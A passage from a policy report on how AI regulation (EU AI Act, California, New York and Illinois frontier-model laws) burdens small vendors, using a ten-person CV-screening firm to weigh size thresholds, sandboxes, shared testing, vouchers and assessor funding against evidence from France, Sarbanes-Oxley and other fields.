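The laws count the computing used in the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes its supplier's frontier model might seem to exceed the threshold. California and New York avoid this by counting only the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Illinois's law lacks that wording. But all three laws also require a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output", and a model that only scores CVs is not.

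A biased shortlist wouldn't be a critical safety incident anyway. The term covers events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of its model, and harm from catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

These laws also do not cover an HR software company with billions in sales if it trains no frontier model. Because they leave out application vendors of every size, they give a ten-person company no advantage over its larger competitors.

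### What the high thresholds miss

The revenue test measures what a developer sold last year. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train one of the most powerful models in the world without having to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. It would still have to report incidents, but in both New York and Illinois the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers.

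New York's original act would have covered that laboratory, because it based coverage on computing spending instead of revenue. It also covered some much cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. An article on the legal site JD Supra puts the threshold for distilled models at $5 million in computing costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The final text doesn't mention distillation.

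California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models, which the law's thresholds might miss, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more laws. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this.

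### French firms with 49 employees

Size thresholds can also affect what size firms choose to be. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws apply from 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and give the labour ministry detailed information on its staff, among other duties.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged just below 50 employees and dropped sharply at 50, where additional labour laws apply. American data didn't show this pattern. From the size of the bulge and the shortage of larger firms, the paper estimated that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

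France's duties on larger firms cost its economy an estimated 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the difference comes from unemployment, because France's minimum wage and strong unions keep wages from falling when larger firms hire less. If wages did fall, small firms' profits would rise by about 7%, since they would pay lower wages without having the duties. Workers and large firms would lose. An exemption can therefore act as a subsidy to firms below the size threshold.

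Some of the bulge may exist only in the tax files. In 2022 the economists Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu compared these files with payroll records and found a much smaller drop at 50 employees in the payroll records, which suggests that many firms under-reported their staff to the tax authority. Garicano and colleagues had tested whether evasion changed their results and concluded that it did not.

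The French costs mostly grew with each employee, whereas AI assurance costs are mostly fixed. The model that Garicano and colleagues used can show what a fixed cost would do. In their worked example, output grows with the square root of staff numbers. Suppose a firm would ideally have n employees. Measured in salaries, its yearly profit at that size is n. If it stops at a smaller size N, its profit is 2√(nN) − N. The difference between the two is:

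(√n − √N)²

If crossing the threshold costs F salaries a year, the firm stays at N as long as this difference is less than F, which means as long as n is below (√N + √F)². With a cost of one salary a year, ignoring any change in wages, the results are:

| Largest size below the threshold | Firms that stop there would otherwise have had up to | Share of its staff the largest of them gives up |
|---|---|---|
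| 9 | 16 | 44% |
| 49 | 64 | 23% |
| 249 | 281 | 12% |
| 749 | 804 | 7% |

The same cost distorts hiring decisions much more when the threshold is low. Under the AI Act's original limit for the simplified quality system, the ten-person company had a reason to let one employee go. Raising the limit to 250 employees removed that incentive and created a weaker one for much larger firms. The effect at 250 should be smaller than the table suggests, because a firm that outgrows SME status keeps the simplified form and the lower fines as a small mid-cap.

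Even small costs can affect how many people firms employ. In the worked example, a 1% tax on wages plus 7% of one salary leaves no firms with 50 to 59 employees. France has since softened its thresholds, so many duties begin only after a firm has exceeded the limit for five years in a row.

### American companies that skip the audit

The closest precedent for relaxing assurance itself is in accounting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. Regulators repeatedly postponed the audit for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million, and in 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent. Managers of exempt companies must still assess their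 own controls, much as the ten-person company assesses its own tool.

The exemption saved companies a lot of money. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below the limit and found that the rule nearly doubled audit fees for those it covered. The covered companies also reported earnings more cautiously, which usually indicates better accounts, but the rule reduced small companies' market value overall.

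Some companies took steps to remain exempt. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with a reason to keep the value of their traded shares below $75 million invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and announced more bad news. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. A company can manage the value of its traded shares more easily than its number of employees, so AI vendors might do less to stay under a staff limit.

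Exempt companies' accounts also seem to have suffered. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees, but that those that didn't fix weak controls lost $719 million in future earnings. They also estimated that shares were overvalued by $935 million for a time because companies hadn't disclosed the weaknesses. This was mostly a transfer from investors who bought at the inflated price to those who sold, so it shouldn't be added to the $719 million. Even without it, the exemption's estimated cost was nearly twice its savings.

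These costs are less certain than the savings, because nobody had audited the controls and the researchers had to estimate which companies had hidden problems. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that exempt companies generally corrected their published accounts more often than audited companies did. That comparison is weaker evidence, since small companies might make more mistakes with or without an audit.

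The lesson for AI is mostly about self-assessment, because managers who checked their own controls missed or concealed problems that an auditor would probably have found. The AI Act lets both large and small vendors of hiring tools assess themselves, so the same weakness could affect any of their files.

### Whether risk follows size

The main objection to this relief is that harm depends on what a system does and how many people it affects, not on the size of the firm that built it. Software lets a tiny firm reach a huge number of people. The company's ten staff could be scoring two million applicants a year if a national job board bought their tool, while a vendor with 700 staff might serve a few specialised employers.

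Exempting many small vendors can also affect a large number of people in total. A hundred firms that each score 14,000 applications a year affect as many people as one firm that scores 1.4 million. Small vendors might make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one tool rejects unfairly could succeed with another. But if most of them license the same language model, their tools may all share its biases.

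The argument for considering a firm's size is that small firms spread compliance costs over fewer uses. If the ten-person company spends €79,000–92,000 a year on compliance and scores 14,000 applications, it spends about €6 per application. A rival that scores 100 times as many would spend 6 cents at the same total cost, or 60 cents if its compliance cost ten times as much. If the duties prevent €2 of harm per application, their benefit exceeds their cost for the rival but not for the small company, even though every applicant counts equally.

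That argument supports basing the threshold on reach rather than staff numbers, which are only a rough substitute. The EU already does this for online platforms, where its strictest rules begin at 45 million monthly users. A hiring law could likewise require a basic bias test from every vendor and the full file only from those handling more than, say, 50,000 applications a year.

A threshold based on reach would do worse than one based on staff or revenue on the tests California set for its own definitions. A vendor can't know before launch how many applications it will score, and an outsider can't easily check the number if employers own the logs. Vendors close to the limit might also turn customers away, as French firms stopped hiring to stay under theirs. Staff numbers and revenue are poor measures of risk, but a firm can work them out from its payroll and accounts.

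The AI Act partly answers the objection, because its duties depend on how a system is used, and the vendor's size affects only the form of proof and the penalty. The approach fails if the simplified form of proof leaves out something that would reveal a biased tool. The rules on testing and monitoring are the same for vendors of every size, so the weakest part of the EU's relief is the low maximum fine.

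### Splitting a firm to stay small

A size limit also gives owners a reason to split one company into several. All three American laws prevent the simplest version of this by adding up the revenue of every company under common control, so a developer with $900 million in sales gains nothing by moving half of them to a subsidiary.

However, the rule counts an investor's revenue only if the investor controls the laboratory. An investor with a large minority stake may supply the laboratory's money and computing power without controlling it. That would matter for a laboratory that earns little itself but has a very rich backer.

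The EU's SME definition goes further by normally counting all the staff of linked firms and a proportionate share of the staff of partner firms. Two companies of 130 people with the same owner therefore count as one company of 260. As with the two-year rule, the AI Act's definition of an SME doesn't mention these counting rules and refers only to the article that sets the limits. A court would probably apply them anyway, because the limits are easy to avoid without them.

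Owners also have subtler options, such as using independent contractors, who don't count as staff, or licensing the tool to separately owned resellers. The turnover limit restricts both to some extent. Resellers that sell the tool under their own names also take on the provider's duties, so each might need a file for the same tool, and that duplication would be expensive.

### Customers who want the full file anyway

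Customers can still ask for safety evidence that the law exempts a small vendor from providing. *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, advice to businesses from the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, says that most companies outside the act may still feel its effects when customers check their vendors. For example, an employer that has to explain its hiring software to its works council may want the full test results even if the vendor was allowed to use a short form.

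The simplified EU form offers the ten-person company little protection here. The law requires notified bodies to accept it, but the company doesn't use a notified body. Its customers can refuse the form, and an authority that inspects the company can still ask for whatever it needs to check compliance.

Larger customers can also use contracts to shift their own duties onto a small vendor. The German AI Association asked legislators to stop this, arguing that a provider can't be responsible for how a customer uses its tool if it has no say in that use. The 2026 amendments do not ban the practice.

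Answering customers' questionnaires could cost the company more than the shorter legal form saves. If each of its 47 customers sent its own questionnaire and each took ten hours to answer, the work would cost about €15,000 a year at €32 an hour, the wage in the CEPS study. A form that halved the work on the product file would bring a one-time saving of €2,750–8,250. A single set of questions that most employers accepted would help the company more than a shorter legal form.

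Some small listed companies likewise pay for an audit of their controls although the law exempts them, presumably because it reassures investors or lenders. For years investors couldn't easily tell which companies had done so. In 2020 the US securities regulator extended the exemption to many companies with revenue below $100 million, and it also added a box to the cover of the annual report that shows whether an auditor has checked the controls. The EU could add a similar box to its public database of high-risk systems to show employers whether a vendor had used the simplified form and whether anyone outside the vendor had tested the tool.

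## Sandboxes, shared testing and subsidised assessment

Governments can also keep the safety standard as it is and help small firms with the cost of meeting it. A regulator can advise a vendor before launch, a public body can build testing tools for many vendors to share, and a subsidy can cover part of an assessor's fee. Job applicants should keep their full protection under any of these measures, so the main question is how many firms the help reaches.

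### How an AI sandbox works

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops and tests a product with a regulator's guidance, usually before selling it. The AI Act requires every EU country to run at least one AI sandbox or take part in another country's.

Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to write detailed rules for these schemes. The rules must open sandboxes to any provider that meets fair and transparent criteria. Applicants must get an answer within three months, and SMEs pay nothing except, in some cases, exceptional costs. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 but had not adopted it by spring 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026).

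Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026) describes a rehearsal in which the German network regulator, the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse worked with two medical device companies for about five months. They concluded that a sandbox should take only firms with a specific legal question that matters to many others and is too hard for a lawyer to settle. Applicants also need software that is ready to test but still open to change, suitable data, and competent staff with time to spare.

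The ten-person company might qualify with the question of how a vendor can prove that its hiring tool is unbiased when another firm trained the model. It would have more trouble finding the staff time.

Once a firm is admitted to the sandbox, it and the authority agree a plan that sets out the tests, method and timetable. The plan can include trials in real conditions. For example, an employer might run the CV screener alongside its normal recruitment and compare the two shortlists. The authority advises on risks and can stop the trial if the firm can't reduce a serious risk.

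The German rehearsal never reached testing, because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. A sandbox might not solve the data problem for the ten-person company either. The Act lets participants reuse personal data for projects that serve the public interest, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains, but a commercial CV screener probably wouldn't qualify.

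### What a firm leaves with

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and learned, which the firm can use in its conformity assessment. According to the European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". This is weaker than the legal presumption of conformity that a firm gets by following a harmonised standard, and the report covers only the requirements the firm worked on in the sandbox.

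Authorities can't fine a participant under the Act if it sticks to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection is worth little to the ten-person company, whose maximum fine for most breaches is €30,000, but much more to a firm with sales of €1 billion. Participants are still liable for damage to other people, so an applicant harmed by the tool during a trial could sue.

The report could help the company most with employers who can't judge its tool for themselves. But the authority can publish the report only if the company agrees, and a company with a poor report will refuse. If publication became common, employers might treat a missing report as a bad sign.

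### What the British sandbox did for start-ups

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one to start-ups that wanted to test new financial products. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering and were 50% more likely to raise any. If 10 in 100 similar firms would otherwise have raised money, about 15 in 100 would do so after entering. Entrants were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

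The regulator admitted firms in successive groups, so researchers can compare a firm that had just joined with firms the regulator admitted later. The study's working paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), also compared entrants with a large group of similar firms that never joined, using funding data from 2014 to 2019.

Small and young firms gained most. More of the money came from first-time investors and from investors outside Britain, who would have known least about the firms. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance. This pattern fits the theory that assurance helps unknown firms most, and suggests that the regulator's advice was also useful.

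The main weakness is that the regulator chose the entrants. It looked for innovative firms that were ready to test, which investors favour anyway. Staggered entry accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for firms applying just as their business takes off. Investors may also have valued selection by the regulator more than anything the firm did in the sandbox, in which case the effect would shrink if every applicant got a place.

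The Future of Life Institute reports a widely quoted figure that firms that completed testing in the British sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. With a proper comparison group, the increase is 15%, which shows how much selection into the sandbox can matter.

The sandbox might also have moved money from firms outside it to firms inside. However, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports evidence of benefits beyond the participants.

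For a start-up that would have raised €1 million, 15% more is €150,000, about what the AI Act would cost the ten-person company in its first year. But the comparison with finance is loose, because a British financial firm often needs the regulator's authorisation to trade, and the sandbox helped with that, while the CV screener's maker approves its own product. Cornelli and colleagues measured funding, survival and patents, so their results don't show whether customers were safer.

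### The EU's sandboxes in late 2026

The 27 EU countries originally had until August 2026 to open their AI sandboxes. When the EU moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, only Spain had a working one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Spain's first round has since finished.

| Scheme | Dates | Applications | Admitted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's sandbox | April 2025 – June 2026 | 44 | 12 | 11 |
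| German rehearsal | 2025 | Two invited firms | 2 | 2 |
| EUSAiR pilots | April – September 2026 | – | Up to 90 planned | – |
| EU-level sandbox | Not yet open | – | – | – |

*El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Spanish Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2025) lists the 12 systems. Two were for employment. One matches freelancers with projects, and the other ranks candidates on the job board InfoJobs by comparing their CVs with a vacancy. The InfoJobs tool does almost exactly what the ten-person company's tool does, but InfoJobs is one of Spain's best-known recruitment sites. Another of the 12 places went to Airbus.

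It isn't clear how many participants were small. In 2025 Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation expected up to 18 SMEs and six start-ups at the opening meeting, but in 2026 it gave the same numbers for the companies behind the 44 applications. Its 2026 announcement, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial*, puts the cost at about €4.3 million, or €390,000 for each system that finished, which is roughly twice what the ten-person company would spend on its first year of compliance.

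If all 27 countries ran a sandbox of that size, they would admit 324 systems in each round. Commission officials expected simpler quality systems to help about 7,000 more small firms, so fewer than one in twenty of those firms would get a place per round. A sandbox of this kind can't be the main way small vendors comply.

The sandbox can also help firms that didn't take part, because Spain used the participants' experience to improve its technical guides to the high-risk requirements, which anyone can download free. If 7,000 firms used the guides, the whole scheme would have cost about €600 per firm. The guides don't have the legal force of a harmonised standard, but vendors can follow them until the standards arrive.

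Spain chose its 12 participants to cover a variety of sectors. If it had drawn some of them by lottery from the qualified applicants, researchers could have compared winners with losers and avoided the problem in the British study. Spain plans further rounds under a national AI bill, so it could still use a lottery.

The EU-funded EUSAiR pilots offer advice, digital testing and real-world trials. EUSAiR's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes* first scheduled them for October 2025 to April 2026, but Vouched, a company that won a place, gives the later dates in the table. Only a national authority or its EU equivalent can run a sandbox under the Act, so a pilot report probably lacks the legal weight of a sandbox exit report.

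The EU-level sandbox would be of little use to the ten-person company. The law lets the Commission's AI Office open one and gives SMEs priority, but the sandbox covers only systems that the office supervises. According to the preamble to the EU's 2026 amendments, these are mainly systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Systems built into very large online platforms count too. Hardly any small firm fits either description, and a vendor that licenses its model from another company doesn't. The law firm CMS expected the scheme to start in 2028.

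Timing also limits the national sandboxes. Suppose a start-up with ten staff applies for a place on 2 August 2027, waits three months for an answer and stays five months, as the German companies did. It leaves in April 2028, four months after the hiring rules take effect. By then it has paid €416,000 in wages. A competitor that launched in November 2027 without any supervision could keep selling under the transitional rule.

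Since results count across the EU, vendors might also seek out the most lenient authority, as Marcelin warns. On 4 December 2026 member states agreed common but non-binding principles for sandboxes in all sectors, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal behind them as a quiet attempt at "bottom-up regulatory simplification". The principles allow temporary exemptions from legal requirements, whereas the AI Act's sandboxes suspend fines and leave the duties in place.

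### Shared laboratories and advice centres

The EU also pays for places where firms can test AI. Its four Testing and Experimentation Facilities cover farming, healthcare, manufacturing and smart cities. The Commission and member states are to provide more than €220 million over five years, or about €11 million a year for each facility. A small firm with a traffic-management system can get subsidised tests in real streets, but none of the four covers recruitment.

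Over 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs offer more general help, including a chance to try a technology before investing in it. They can also check whether a product is ready for a sandbox, help define the legal question and refer the vendor to a suitable testing site. Intellera estimates that hubs could cut a 150-person firm's yearly bill by €72,000, but nobody has tested this estimate. The published figures are mostly budgets and numbers of sites, so they can't be used to tell how many small firms have met a legal requirement more cheaply.

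A public test set would help hiring-tool vendors more than another advice centre would. A public body could collect 14,000 CVs from applicants who agree to state their ethnic origin, keep the CVs on its own computers, and test each vendor's tool there. If collecting and maintaining the set cost €500,000 and 50 vendors split the cost equally, each would pay €10,000. Vendors couldn't tune their tools to CVs they had never seen, and employers could compare results from the same test.

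### Free testing software

Some of the tools already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. A developer supplies the test cases and a rule for marking the answers, and Inspect runs the test on models from different suppliers and logs every answer.

The ten-person company could use Inspect for the test that changes the names on CVs. When its supplier retires a model, the company could run the same test on the replacement, or on a competitor's model, by changing a setting. So Inspect reduces the cost of switching suppliers as well as the cost of compliance. An outsider could also check the logs. But the company would still have to write the test itself.

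*The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) proposes a framework for choosing tests in AI sandboxes. It notes that tests have to suit the setting where people use the system, and that the growing number of available tests follow no common standard. Finding them, installing them and combining their results takes a lot of work. A large firm can assign an engineer to this for a month, while a small firm may give up and write its own tests.

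Singapore has gone further towards a common format. Its AI Verify toolkit, which the government launched in 2022 and later made open source, combines software tests with questions about a firm's procedures. The government has also mapped the framework to ISO/IEC 42001 and to the US government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk, so a firm can see where it can reuse evidence. In 2025 a Singaporean pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot was a useful trial of outside testing on real products, but there is little evidence of what a small vendor would save with any of these tools.

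### Vouchers and scarce assessors

A voucher lets a small firm buy testing or advice with public money. Governments have sometimes handed out vouchers for research and design services by lottery, so economists have studied them with unusually good methods.

In 2004 the Netherlands offered small firms 100 vouchers, each worth up to €7,500, for work by a public research institute. About 1,000 firms applied. The economists Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg compared firms that received vouchers with those that applied without success, and found that about eight in ten vouchers paid for work the firm would not otherwise have commissioned. A later trial in Manchester offered £4,000 vouchers for creative services. Firms that received them did better after six months, but the advantage had gone after a year.

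These trials suggest that an AI testing voucher would lead small firms to buy tests they would otherwise skip, though perhaps only once. At €2,000 a day, a €7,500 voucher buys less than four days of an outside tester's time. Bias checks need repeating after major changes, so a single voucher wouldn't cover the cost for long.

Vouchers also work badly where assessors are scarce. If every qualified assessor is fully booked, vouchers mainly let them charge more, and firms without vouchers pay the higher price. The AI Act's requirement that notified bodies reduce their fees for SMEs could also backfire, since a busy assessor has reason to serve full-fee customers first.

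The European Union therefore tried to increase the supply of assessors in its 2026 amendments. Where product laws have a single procedure for authorising assessors, an organisation can also use it to qualify for AI. Bodies already authorised under those laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in the products concerned for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, and any body without AI authorisation by then will have to stop these assessments. The duties for such products begin about six months later, so the period may end just as demand rises.

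The amendments also limit demand for notified bodies. Some product laws let manufacturers follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, and the EU has clarified that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't remove this option. The option will help only if the standards exist. The medical device backlog grew because new rules came in before there were enough assessors, and makers of AI-controlled machinery could face a similar backlog.

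### One certificate for many buyers

A vendor saves most when one piece of evidence satisfies several laws or customers. Since 1981, for example, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's chemical safety tests if the laboratories followed agreed methods. In 2019 the OECD estimated that this saved governments and industry about €309 million a year. Countries first had to agree on the methods and inspect each other's laboratories, and no such agreement exists for bias tests. FedRAMP has the same aim within the US government, although its old sponsorship rule kept many small vendors out.

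The 2026 amendments encourage companies to reuse compliance work across EU laws. A product's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software, counts towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A manufacturer can also add the AI procedures to a quality system it already has under a product law. Neither provision helps the ten-person company much, because software that customers use only through a browser mostly falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and the company has no existing quality system.

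The company could instead buy a private certificate, ISO/IEC 42001. The rough estimate for a firm of ten is $64,000. With two follow-up audits, that comes to about €23,000–27,000 a year over the certificate's three-year life. Answering its 47 customers' questionnaires takes about €15,000 of staff time, so the certificate wouldn't pay for itself even if it replaced all of them. But an average customer brings in €21,000 a year, so the certificate would be worth having if it won the company two customers it would otherwise lose.

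That gain lasts only while some rivals lack the certificate. After that, employers will expect it, and a newcomer must buy it before selling anything. A private certificate can become a cost of entry even if no law requires it.

American doctors have had a similar dispute over board certification, which is voluntary under the law but required by many hospitals and insurers. In 2018 a group of internists sued the American Board of Internal Medicine over its requirement to keep renewing the certificate, and the courts dismissed the case. Competition between certifiers would help hold down the price of an AI certificate if they all tested against the same public standard. If each buyer preferred a different certificate, small vendors would have to pay for several.

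### Who pays the assessor

Vendors usually choose and pay their own assessors, so an assessor that reports a failure risks losing a client. Large vendors have the most influence, because losing a client that pays €500,000 a year hurts an assessor more than losing one that pays €20,000.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in a randomised trial with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the 473 plants in the sample, the regulator assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. In the second year, it also paid auditors for accuracy.

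Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method.

AI assurance could copy this design. Vendors would pay into a fund according to their sales, and the regulator would assign the assessors. A small vendor would pay less, and employers could put more trust in its certificate because the vendor couldn't have picked a lenient assessor. Large vendors would pay more than their own assessments cost and would probably object. Public funding also creates a conflict of interest, because a ministry that has spent €390,000 on a participant may not want to announce that the participant's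 product failed.

### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Most of the stronger evidence comes from other fields.

| Measure | Best evidence | Could the ten-person company use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned assessors, paid from a common fund | Randomised trial of pollution audits | No |
| Vouchers | Lotteries for research and design services | Only if a local scheme covers AI testing |
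| Sandboxes | Comparison of British financial start-ups, with doubts about selection | Not yet; new ones are due by August 2027 |
| One test accepted by many buyers | OECD's estimate of savings for chemicals | Partly, by buying a private certificate |
| Free testing software | Working tools, but little evidence of savings | Yes |
| Testing facilities and innovation hubs | Budgets and numbers of sites | Hubs only |
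| Reuse of evidence between EU laws | The legal text | Hardly |

Today the company could draft its file with Spain's guides, run its name test in Inspect and ask the nearest hub to review the result. These steps are cheap and don't require waiting for a regulator, but they mostly save writing and engineering time. The company would still have to find its own test CVs and pay for any outside audit. It could also prepare a sandbox application, but delaying a launch for a place it might not get would be risky.
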